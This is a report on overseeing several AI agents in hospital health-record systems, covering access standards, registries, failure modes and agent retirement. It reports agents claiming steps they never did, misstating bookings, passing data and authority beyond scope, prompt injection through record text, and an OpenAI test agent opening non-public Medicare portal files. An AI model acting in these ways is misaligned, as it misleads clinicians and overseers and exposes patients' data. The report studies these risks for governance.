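# Governing and monitoring multiple AI agents in healthcare information systems

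## What AI agents do in hospital record systems

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps and uses tools to pursue a goal. In a hospital, most of those tools connect to the electronic health record (EHR), the main patient record and the software that holds it. An agent with the right access can look up a lab result, draft a note, prepare a prescription or move an appointment. Governing such agents means deciding what each one may do, and checking and recording what it does. The components that do this are called the oversight layer. Hospitals have had parts of this layer, such as staff accounts, limited permissions and access logs, for decades. But those controls were mostly designed for accounts used by people, and a hospital may now have several agents from several companies working on one patient's record in the same hour.

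### The record and the ways into it

An EHR holds a patient's diagnoses, orders, medicines, notes and test results, and usually the appointments and bills as well. Staff use it through screens, while other software uses an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. The usual standard for health records is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by the standards body HL7. FHIR divides the record into units called resources, such as the patient, the encounter (a visit or a hospital stay) and the medication order. There are around 150 others, according to Subramanian's *FHIR Explained*. Software can create, read, update, search for and delete resources over the web. Because resources are separate, a hospital can control access to them finely. For example, it can let an agent read medication orders without letting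 it change them.

Nearly all US hospitals have FHIR-based APIs, but they still exchange much of their data in other ways. According to *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2026), slides from the federal health IT office (ASTP/ONC), 93% of hospitals had these APIs in 2024, up from 84% in 2019. In a 2024 hospital survey, 91% brought clinical data from outside technology into the EHR, but only 52% used a standards-based API for at least one clinical purpose. The gap is wider for administrative work. For prior authorization (an insurer's approval before it will pay for a drug or procedure), 76% of hospitals took in outside data and 24% used a standards-based API to do so. For scheduling and intake, the figures were 68% and 26%. An agent that books appointments or deals with insurers will therefore often use custom connections, and a hospital that monitors only its FHIR traffic will miss part of what the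 agent does.

FHIR also suits programs whose developers know in advance what data they will need. In the traditional way of having a language model summarize a chart, a developer writes code that fetches the patient's ID, queries one database for medicines and another for lab results, and passes the results to the model (HIT Consultant, 2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the model choose some of the data to request. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard for two-way connections between data sources and AI tools. An MCP server provides a list of tools, such as one that returns a patient's medication list, and the agent chooses among them as it works. The server can turn each choice into an ordinary FHIR request, so the two standards can be used together. HIT Consultant gave the example, from February 2026, of an EHR vendor that had opened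 its record to agents through MCP. The expected uses were summaries, documentation, scheduling and drug-interaction warnings.

In the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, the host is the application that coordinates the language model, and each client is a connection that the host opens to one server. Servers receive only the context they need and have no access to each other. The host holds the full conversation, enforces the security policies and handles the user's consent. This design is sensible for a desktop assistant, but in a hospital the host may belong to the company that sold the agent. The hospital then relies on that company for those checks unless it adds its own.

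### Predictive models, chatbots and agents

Much of the AI that hospitals already run only makes predictions. A predictive model takes in data and returns a classification or a risk score, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do. ASTP (2025) found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI inside their EHR in 2024.

A chatbot returns text, and the clinician still has to take any action that follows. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link between ChatGPT and records held in Epic, a widely used EHR. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary with references to the chart. In OpenAI's own evaluation of how well the model reads and summarizes records, physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings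 and 27 clinical uses.

AI agents carry out tasks that older tools leave to the user. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) give an example in *AI agents in clinical practice*, an evidence map of the field. An older tool produces a list of clinics to call, while an agent finds the contacts, calls the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot. This makes mistakes more serious. They point out that a transcription error in an ordinary dictation tool leaves a flawed note, but the same error in an agent's workflow could queue a medication order before a clinician steps in.

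Where exactly agents begin is less settled than this suggests. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties:

- it runs in several steps, with earlier results shaping later ones
- it calls on outside tools or databases as needed
- it keeps track of its task from step to step
- it divides work among several roles or modules

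They left out static prediction, single-turn question answering and plain text generation. By that test, a scribe that only turns a recorded conversation into a note is not an agent, yet the evidence map by Xu and colleagues includes one, Sunoh.ai. Product labels don't help much either, because one product can combine several of these abilities. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, treat prediction, generation and goal-directed action as capabilities that can coexist in one system, rather than as successive generations of technology. For oversight, it is probably more useful to know whether a product can change the record, or send something out of the hospital, before a person has looked.

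### The main kinds of agent

AI agents in hospital record systems most often do six kinds of work. The table gives typical access for each kind, though real products vary. Medication reconciliation produces one correct list of a patient's medicines by comparing what the patient takes at home with what the hospital has ordered. Coding translates clinical notes into billing codes.

| Work | What the agent reads | What it writes |
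|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The recorded conversation, earlier notes, test results | A draft visit note or discharge summary |
| Medication reconciliation | The home medication list, hospital orders, allergies, relevant lab results | A proposed list of drugs to continue, change or stop; draft prescriptions |
| Prior authorization | The order, the diagnosis, supporting notes, the insurer's criteria | A request to the insurer; the insurer's answer, back into the record |
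| Scheduling | Calendars, referrals, the patient's preferences | New, moved or cancelled appointments |
| Coding | Notes, orders, procedures | Proposed billing codes |
| Patient messaging | The patient's message, recent notes and results | A draft reply, or in some products the reply itself |

AI agents are most widely used for documentation. *Health Systems Accelerate AI Adoption, with 67% Increase in Multi-Solution Deployment* (2026), a press release from the market-research firm Eliciting Insights, reports a survey of executives at 120 US health systems. Of these systems, 68% had adopted AI for note-taking, 43% for helping clinicians make their documentation more complete, 36% for coding and 36% for drafting replies to patients. The release's overall figure of 75% includes health systems that only plan to use AI. Many of the products do no more than produce a draft, so they count as agents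 only on the looser definition.

These kinds of agent overlap. IntelliCare, one of the systems in the evidence map, listens to the visit, drafts the note and fills in billing codes. A hospital that thinks it has bought only a scribe may therefore also have a coding tool, with the access that coding requires.

Prior authorization suits an agent because most of the work is searching for proof. In the ASTP/ONC slides, Mark Kramer of MITRE, a US research organization, described a 38-year-old soccer player whose doctor has ordered an MRI scan of his knee. The insurer will pay only after at least 14 days of conservative treatment. He has had that treatment, but somebody has to find the record of it in the notes and present it clearly. The insurer may use software too. Cohere Health, whose product automates authorization decisions, claims to handle more than 12 million requests a year and to approve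 90% of submissions automatically. Xu and colleagues note that these figures come from the vendor and call for an independent audit.

Hospitals also use AI to appeal denied insurance claims. Epic says about 1,000 hospitals use its tool to draft these appeals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*. Using similar tools, Mount Sinai in New York reported a 3% increase in overturned denials, worth an estimated $12 million a year.

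Scheduling agents include voice systems such as Zocdoc's, which talks callers through booking an appointment. Related agents manage beds. Kontakt.io's, for example, combines a language model with location sensors to predict which beds will become free and where patients are being delayed.

Of these tasks, only medication reconciliation is missing from the evidence map, which lists 29 systems. The map covers the literature only up to October 2025, so products may well have appeared since, but this kind of agent has the least public evidence behind it. The evidence for the others isn't strong either. Xu and colleagues grade it from E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) to E3 (a randomized or similar trial with outcomes that matter to patients). They grade 20 of the 29 systems E0 and the other nine E1, which means early testing by observation or simulation.

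### How far deployment has gone

According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in production and adds 12 or more a month, enough to double the total in about six months. Mount Sinai has more than 100 live use cases and built about a third of them itself. These counts cover AI in general, including sepsis detection and computer vision at Inova and imaging tools at Mount Sinai, so the number of agents can't be determined from them. Both hospitals have turned to a shared management platform to keep up.

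Surveys that count only agents find much lower use, and their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI* reported in February 2026 on a survey by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, in which 43% of respondents were piloting or testing agents. Only 3% had put any into live workflows, and a third had no plans to explore them in the next year or two. The consultancy Deloitte got a higher figure when it surveyed 100 technology executives in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment* reported that 61% of them were already building or implementing agents. Half of Deloitte's respondents worked for health plans rather than health systems, and "building or implementing" includes projects that patients and nurses have not yet used. The two surveys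 are compatible if most of the activity is still in preparation. Deloitte also found that 82% of the early adopters were giving priority to systems of several agents that coordinate work across departments, so there is interest in running agents together before there is much experience with running them singly.

The agents in use are mostly administrative, executives told Becker's Hospital Review. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, uses an agent to sort incoming IT problems. It handled over 150,000 in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Other agents there confirm, move and cancel appointments, or compare clinical notes with insurers' requirements. Northwestern Medicine has had early success with agents for administrative work, documentation support and coding, where it can tolerate some errors. Its vice president of information services said their use in high-stakes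 clinical work is still at a very early stage.

Mass General Brigham's chief information and digital officer, Jane Moran, said her organization had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but has kept them in the departments that first tried them. In October, Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, reported on technology leaders, including Mass General Brigham's, who were still ruling out some uses of AI.

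All these figures come from surveys, executives and vendors, and executives who talk to the trade press have some reason to talk about successes. The sources broadly agree, though, that drafting tools are common, administrative agents are spreading, and agents that change clinical parts of the record are rare.

### One discharge, four agents

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is in hospital with a blood clot in her lung. Her doctors started her on apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that keeps blood from clotting), at 10 mg twice a day for the first seven days and 5 mg twice a day after that. She is going home after five days, so her dose has to change two days later, when she is at home. Before she fell ill, she took ibuprofen for a sore knee. She should now stop, because taking it with apixaban raises her risk of bleeding.

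Four agents work on her record that morning. The summary agent reads the notes from her stay and drafts the discharge summary for her family doctor. The medication agent compares her home medication list with the hospital's orders and proposes a new list that adds apixaban and removes ibuprofen. The authorization agent sends her insurer a request to cover the apixaban. The bed agent looks for signs that she is ready to leave and then marks the bed as free.

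These jobs all depend on the patient's medication list. The summary repeats it, the request to the insurer quotes a drug and dose from it, and her bed should not go to someone else until her prescription is settled. If the summary agent reads the list before the medication agent has corrected it, she can go home with the wrong instructions even though each agent did its own job properly.

Baydili and colleagues argue that agents increase the need for bounded permissions, auditability, error recovery and human escalation. Most of these turn up along the path of a single action. Here the medication agent wants to enter the discharge prescription for apixaban:

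1. The agent identifies itself, and its identity matches an entry in the agent registry, the hospital's list of its agents with each one's owner, purpose, version and permissions.
2. Its access token, a digital pass, carries a scope: a named permission, in this case to prepare medication orders for this patient.
3. A policy gate, the component that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's request before it reaches the record, checks the prescription, perhaps with the help of a supervisor agent whose job is to check other agents' work.
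4. The prescription waits as a draft write, an entry that takes effect only on acceptance, until her doctor reads and approves it.
5. The EHR stores the approved prescription as an active order, which the other three agents can now read.
6. The system adds an entry to the audit trail, the stored record of who or what read or changed which data, when and on whose authority; this one names both the agent and the doctor.

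## What goes wrong when several agents share a record

The apixaban prescription can pass all six steps and still be wrong. The registry, the scope and the policy gate establish which agent is acting and what it may do. They show much less about where the agent got its information, which in a shared record often comes from another agent.

Some failures need only one agent. Five others need at least two:

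- one agent writes an error into the chart, and another reads it as fact
- two agents pursue goals that conflict
- two agents place the same order or send the same message
- one agent passes another more data or authority than it should have
- several agents contribute to an outcome, and nobody can tell which one caused it

### What one agent can get wrong alone

An agent can misread the record. In *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a test of question answering over FHIR data, three set-ups that answered in a single turn scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for correctness. Agents often searched the wrong type of resource, and even with the right data they misread some of its fields. Doses that change over time also cause errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a pregnant woman whose record listed two prescriptions for the antidepressant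 venlafaxine, one for 225 mg once a day and one for 150 mg twice a day. The AI system added them up to 525 mg and recommended stopping both. But the 225 mg prescription had replaced the other, and the record noted that she wasn't taking them together.

An agent can also misreport what it has done. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with patients, found that some weaker agents claimed to have completed steps they hadn't carried out. Some stronger ones told the patient that an appointment was on 2 July when they had booked it for 3 July. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an urgent cardiology referral into its plan for a patient but never created the order.

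An agent may also act differently when it repeats the same task. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 50 tasks in a simulated record system. They ran each task five times with identical inputs, at two settings of randomness. With the larger model at the more random setting, 43 tasks led to at least one order, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the coded value, the dose or the substance to be tested changed. The other three combinations of model and setting produced no changes of this last kind, and the researchers warn against generalizing from any of their rates. Their more lasting finding is that the benchmark's pass/fail score can miss these differences. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent failed every run, although its orders differed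 between runs.

### An error in the chart becomes evidence

The error in the discharge example starts with the admission note, which lists apixaban 10 mg twice a day. The next day, a pharmacist adds a note with the full schedule of 10 mg for seven days, then 5 mg. The summary agent copies the dose from the admission note and misses the pharmacist's note. When the medication agent looks for the dose to prescribe, it finds 10 mg in both the hospital's order, which is right for the patient's days in hospital, and the new summary. It treats the summary as confirmation and drafts a 30-day prescription for 10 mg twice a day. The authorization agent repeats that dose to the insurer.

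In 5 mg tablets, the prescription comes to 120 tablets, when she needs 64. If her doctor approves it, she will take double the intended dose for four weeks, with a higher risk of bleeding. Yet each agent can pass its own check:

| Agent | Its own check | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary agent | Every statement has a source in the chart | The admission note gives 10 mg |
| Medication agent | The dose is an accepted one and agrees with the chart | 10 mg twice a day is the normal starting dose, and both the order and the summary give it |
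| Authorization agent | The request matches the prescription | Both give 10 mg |
| Bed agent | The discharge prescription is ready | A prescription is there |

Each check compares an agent's output with its input but not with the pharmacist's note. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes the same point with an invented case from care after surgery, in which an agent uses outdated evidence to draft advice on changing a medicine and doesn't alert staff. The paper concludes that a test of clinical usefulness has to cover how current the evidence is and when the agent alerts staff.

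*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) measured how far an error of this kind spreads. The study used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. One model rewrote a passage in a patient's notes and added a diagnosis that the record did not contain, worded as an open possibility. A second model, linked to the first only through the chart, read the whole record and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. For comparison, it also read a version with the same rewritten passage but without the added diagnosis.

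The main reading model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases where that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% where it rarely does. Across five other models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models nearly always kept the wording tentative, but the repeated diagnoses could still affect care. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 carried over into the summary, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The usual quality scores for summaries did not change detectably.

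Liu and colleagues also tested AI text with no planted error. They inserted AI-written summaries until these made up half the record, and compared the result with records padded to the same length with snippets of human notes. The accuracy rating of the next summary fell by 0.47 points on a five-point scale. This effect is small, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model, but a related measure of text similarity fell for all seven models tested. Human notes that a model had merely rephrased had no such effect, so the harm came from the content of the summaries rather than from AI wording alone. Because all of this text was synthetic, the study shows that errors can spread this way, but not how often they do in today's hospitals.

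AI-written text also stays in the record from one visit to the next, as *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) points out, and developers may later train new models on it. Mistakes in the text can then be copied. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), clinicians reported medication errors, missing diagnoses and invented information in AI-written notes.

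A second opinion from another agent helps little if that agent relies on the first one's account. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied six systems in which several agents discuss a medical question and agree on an answer. Of 14,400 cases, 16.6% contained a finding that the source material did not support, and in 98.4% agents repeated their first views instead of going back to the source. In 35% of first-round syntheses of the agents' views, and 69% of third-round ones, the system deferred to an agent because of its title, such as "radiologist", without checking the evidence. In one case, an agent picked the right answer at first but misread a specimen label in an image as a surgical clamp. The agents built on that mistake in their discussion and all settled on the wrong answer.

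An automated auditor made these judgments. When medical experts reviewed 400 of them, they found 48 false alarms and six misses, so the percentages are approximate. The cases were benchmark questions about texts and images and did not involve a live record or a patient's history over time.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each of the four discharge agents gets its step right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's error doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that all four are right is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%. At least one agent therefore errs in about 7.8% of discharges, or one in 13. *Beyond Single Systems*, a paper on radiology, does the same calculation for five agents that are each 95% accurate and finds a 77% chance that all five are right.

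The agents read the same chart, though, so their errors aren't independent. In the extreme case, all four err on the same patients, those whose chart contains an outdated dose. At least one agent then errs in only 2% of discharges, compared with 7.8% if their errors were independent. But all four err together in that same 2%, whereas with independent errors this would happen about once in six million discharges. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often at least one agent errs, and badly understates how often all four agree on the same wrong dose. Such agreement is more dangerous for the patient than disagreement, which might prompt someone to check the dose.

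The 98% figure may also be too high. If it comes from tests on error-free charts, the same agent may do much worse when it reads a chart that contains another agent's error.

The sum also leaves out corrections, since a later agent can catch an earlier one's mistake. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) planted an upstream error in each of 30 complex clinical cases. A pipeline whose treatment agent could catch and make up for missed diagnoses scored 4.07 points higher than a single model on measures that included error detection and safety. The developers were evaluating their own system on only 30 cases, but the result suggests that adding agents can help if one of them rechecks the others' work.

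A chain of agents can spread errors or remove them, depending on how each agent responds to bad input. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured those responses one agent at a time and combined them to predict how errors would spread through the system. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, against 0.47 for a model that predicted the outcome directly. The test tasks covered general knowledge and reasoning, with no clinical content. If the method carries over to clinical work, a hospital could learn a lot about a chain by giving each agent a known error and checking what it passes on.

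### Conflicting goals and duplicate work

Two agents can also work against each other when neither has made a mistake. The bed agent does its job best if the patient leaves at eleven, but the medication agent does best to wait until the pharmacist has reviewed the list, which may be two in the afternoon. If the bed agent marks the bed as free at eleven, a nurse has a new patient on the way and a reason to hurry the prescription. The hospital has to decide in advance which goal comes first and have a way to enforce that decision.

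There is little direct evidence on conflicts like this one. In the closest measurement, Zhu and colleagues found that agents left contradictory claims unresolved in 9.3% of cases overall. In one of the six systems, the rate rose from 4.7% of the steps audited in the first round of review to 82.2% in the third round of analysis. Some of that rise may reflect which cases last three rounds. Still, it gives little reason to expect that more discussion between agents will settle a dispute.

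When the agents belong to different organizations, no single hospital can set the priorities. The authorization agent asks the insurer to pay for apixaban, while an agent on the insurer's side may look for reasons to refuse. Xu and colleagues warn that such agents could find grounds for denial or tighten the approval criteria, which might cancel out what clinicians gain from faster requests. The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication is about the risks when agents interact across organizations, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

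Agents can place duplicate orders when they check the record at nearly the same time. Suppose the patient needs a kidney test next week because she is taking apixaban. The summary agent and the medication agent both notice this. Each searches for an existing order at 9:02, finds none, and places one at 9:03. Each agent checked before ordering, so a review of either one alone would find nothing wrong. *A Systematic Literature Review on Integrated Deep Learning and Multiagent Vision-Language Frameworks* describes a similar problem in experimental pathology systems. In these systems, if the supervising agent doesn't update its picture of the case, the other agents work from old information and may repeat work or report conflicting findings.

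The same weakness can leave a task undone. If an agent writes in a note that it has made a referral but never creates the order, as happened in *PhysicianBench*, the next agent may read the note and conclude that nothing is left to do.

### Too much data, too much authority

The authorization agent needs the patient's diagnosis, drug and dose, and perhaps a few supporting notes. If it asks the summary agent for her history, it may get everything, including an old psychiatric admission unrelated to her lung condition. It may then send it all to the insurer. The summary agent has permission to read the history and the authorization agent has permission to write to the insurer, but neither has permission to do both.

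*EAIR* (2026) measured this kind of leak among simulated office agents. In one scenario, specialist agents held protected personnel data and a relay agent passed their answers to the requester. The relay forwarded 70 of the 73 items that the specialists had wrongly disclosed. Performance ratings reached the requester in 21 of 30 runs, but salary data never did. In another scenario, a contract review, the system bypassed the only reviewer that held the relevant policy in 149 of 240 runs. Later steps stopped some failures before they reached the final answer, though the relay in the first scenario stopped very few.

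Authority can pass from one agent to another in the same way. The authorization agent can't change a prescription, but it can message the medication agent, which is allowed to draft one. Suppose the insurer prefers a different anticoagulant, and the authorization agent asks for a switch. If the medication agent treats the request as an instruction, the authorization agent has in effect chosen the drug, even though it was built to handle paperwork. A log of permissions would not reveal the problem, because each agent stayed within its limits.

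### Who caused it

If the patient bleeds at home, an investigation will probably start with the prescription, whose log entry lists the medication agent and her doctor. But the summary agent made the first mistake, in another document. The medication agent then used the summary as evidence, and the doctor approved the result. Tracing the error is even harder if one of the agents has no clear owner or has changed since the hospital approved it.

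*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles and identifies this difficulty as one of their main themes. It uses the term "compound opacity" for systems in which each agent may be partly understandable but the path through all of them is not. It also cites research on human-AI teams in which people tended to take the blame for failures while the system got the credit for successes, which gives a doctor who approves an agent's draft reason to worry.

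These reviews describe problems experts expect more than problems that have occurred. Eight of the 21 articles were themselves reviews. In *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gathered 58 sources, only 12 of which dealt with agents in the strict sense. They conclude only that memory, multi-step work and coordination between agents "may amplify" errors and disputes over responsibility.

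### Prompt injection through the record

Prompt injection happens when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and reading material as one stream of text and can't reliably separate them. A health record contains a lot of text from outside the hospital, such as patients' messages, intake forms, uploaded documents and faxes from other clinics. An injection can be accidental, as when a patient pastes in advice from a website that happens to read like a command.

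This can go wrong with a single agent, but a shared record can spread the text to other agents. A messaging agent might copy a patient's words into a note, and the next agent then finds them in a clinical document with no sign that a patient wrote them. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar loss in discussions between agents, where the origin of a claim became harder to see as the claim moved from one agent to the next. The possible damage also depends on what the last agent in the chain can do. An agent that only drafts text for a doctor can mislead the doctor, while one that sends messages or changes orders can act on the text directly.

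Evidence is lacking on how often this happens in hospitals. Li and colleagues list "record poisoning", the corruption of medical data, among the risks researchers have raised, but give no rate.

### The Medicare portal incident

An agent with no link to the organization that holds health data can also gain access to it. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had given the agent a research task on public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Before turning to the portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government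 body. It was an internal agent and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In its notice to the agency, OpenAI added that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the agency gave its minister the same assessment in a briefing.

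The news took three months to reach the public:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
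| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Either way, the company knew for about a month before it told the government.

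At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the response "was not good enough". The company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had taken unintended actions. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during tests, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported, and had told New South Wales about a later case within 48 hours. Disclosure was still voluntary, and OpenAI said it would support making it a legal duty. In November the Australian government accepted its own review's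 recommendation to do so, and Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that it planned to legislate in 2027.

Services Australia had not deployed this agent, so it would not have appeared in any registry or had an assigned scope. An organization's rules for its own agents don't cover agents deployed by outsiders. The system that holds the data has to refuse improper requests itself, whoever sends them, and this applies to old, little-used systems as much as to the main record. The Medicare portal was a standalone legacy system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to move to a newer, better-protected platform.

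A hospital in the same position would also need to notice the intrusion without being told. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the access. Services Australia used its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported, which a hospital that deletes its access logs after 60 days could not have done. The hospital would also need a security email address that is read at night and at weekends by someone with the authority to take a system offline.

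## Keeping an inventory of agents and tracking their changes

The agent registry should list every agent that a hospital has allowed into its systems, and the rest of the oversight layer depends on this record. For example, a policy gate can block a retired agent only if somebody has recorded the retirement.

### What a registry entry holds

An entry should tell a stranger what the hospital approved and who is responsible for it. For the medication agent in the discharge example, it might look like this:

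| Field | Medication agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The deputy chief pharmacist, by name, with a named stand-in |
| Purpose | Propose a medication list for adults who are leaving hospital |
| Model and prompt version | Vendor's model, release 4.2; hospital's prompt, version 11 |
| Tools | Search orders, search notes, look up interactions, prepare a prescription |
| Permissions | Read orders, notes, allergies and lab results; write drafts only |
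| Expiry date | 12 months after approval |

The prompt is the standing instructions that the agent receives with every task. It needs its own version number because adding one sentence to it can change the agent's behavior as much as a new model can. The approval lapses on its expiry date unless somebody renews it.

Each entry should cover one use of a product, so a scribe that also proposes billing codes needs two.

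### From request to retirement

Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) requires a sponsor to present an agent to a committee before anyone buys or uses it. If the agent is for patient care, billing or coding, the AI Review Board must approve each intended use separately. The IT department then adds the agent to a list that gives its current approved scope.

Mount Sinai's policy defines an AI tool as software that "can independently change its own analytical methods". Most agents can't do this, since their model stays the same until the vendor replaces it. Another part of the policy covers all AI technologies, so Mount Sinai presumably doesn't apply the definition literally. A hospital that borrows the text should still leave that phrase out.

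A hospital should test an agent before approving it. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a chapter of a governance handbook, says that any language model in clinical use should, at a minimum, be tested by experts in the field who try to make it produce harmful output. It also advises hospitals to ask the vendor for a model card, a standard summary of the patients a tool is meant for, its known limits and its performance in different groups. A model card can't show how well the tool works on a particular hospital's charts, so the hospital would want its own test cases for the medication agent, including drugs whose dose changes over time and charts with a planted error.

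Mount Sinai requires a new evaluation if an approved tool or its use "materially changes", but the policy doesn't define the phrase. A new model, tool or permission should surely count, and a corrected typo in the prompt probably shouldn't. A simpler rule is to run the standard tests whenever a technical field in the registry entry changes.

The hospital also has to find out when something has changed. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of Rush, a health system in Chicago, described the problem on a panel that Becker's Hospital Review covered. DocuSign, which Rush already used for contracts, began offering to summarize them. "It just showed up as part of an upgrade," he said. Nobody at Rush had requested or reviewed the feature.

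Retirement gets the least attention. "We're really good at addition, we're really bad at subtraction," said Sudipto Srivastava, chief data and analytics officer at Montefiore in New York, on the same panel.

The main danger at this stage is that the agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, outlast the software. When a hospital ends a pilot, the vendor may switch the agent off, but the EHR will keep accepting the credentials until they expire or somebody cancels them. A forgotten scheduled job can then keep reading charts. A thief who finds the credentials in an old configuration file can do anything the agent could, and the agent's former owner is unlikely to notice because they think it is gone.

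To retire an agent safely, the hospital therefore starts by cancelling its credentials and testing that they no longer work. It also deals with any drafts still waiting for approval, keeps the logs and checks which other agents relied on the retired one. Without the medication agent, the bed agent might wait for a prescription that never comes, or treat an old one as ready. Mount Sinai's policy requires staff to retire tools in an ethical, legal and privacy-compliant way. It doesn't mention credentials, though another of the hospital's policies may.

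Access can also persist where nobody thinks to check. On 23 September 2024, a note-taking tool from Otter.ai joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital, where doctors were discussing seven liver patients. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the tool emailed a summary and transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. The tool belonged to a doctor who had left in June 2023. According to a letter from Ontario's privacy commissioner in the AI Incident Database, he had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy. The hospital closed his work account when he left, but the invitations kept arriving at his personal address (Scassa, *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*). Fifteen months after leaving, he installed the tool and gave it access to his calendar.

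The hospital never approved this tool, and the doctor didn't have it when he left, so no registry would have listed it. Removing the doctor from the invitation list would have kept the tool out. When people or agents leave, a hospital has to remove them from calendar invitations, mailing lists and shared folders as well as close their accounts.

### When an owner leaves

An agent keeps running after its owner resigns. Its warnings go to a mailbox that nobody reads, and when the vendor announces a new model, nobody decides whether to test it. To avoid leaving agents unsupervised, a hospital can link the registry to its personnel system, so that the registry flags every agent owned by someone who resigns. The stand-in then takes over until the hospital names a new owner. If nobody agrees to own the agent within, say, two weeks, the hospital can suspend it, but should warn the staff first, since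 they may have stopped doing the work by hand.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) assumes that each agent has a 5% chance per month of losing its owner. The largest of its hypothetical hospitals starts with 22 agents, so an average of 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 agents would lose their owner each month. The chance that none do in a given month is 0.95²², or about 32%. If nobody assigns new owners, about six of the original 22 agents will have no owner after half a year.

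The 5% is an assumption, and it looks high to me for ordinary staff turnover because it implies that 46% of agents lose their owner within a year.

At 2%, the same hospital would gain an ownerless agent about every two months. At either rate, if the hospital checked its registry once a year, some agents would go without an owner for most of a year.

### Agents that never reach the registry

Some agents are never entered in the inventory. In a September 2026 survey of 250 US healthcare leaders who oversee identity security or AI strategy, 72% said their organizations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* reported that the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted the survey. The access-management company Imprivata commissioned it and gains from a high figure, since it launched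 a product for managing the identities of AI agents in March (Imprivata, 2026).

The figure is the share of organizations where somebody sometimes skips approval, so the share of agents running without approval could be much lower. It also includes AI tools that aren't agents. Brinsa points out that the published method leaves out the fieldwork dates, the response rate, the weighting and how the firm recruited its respondents.

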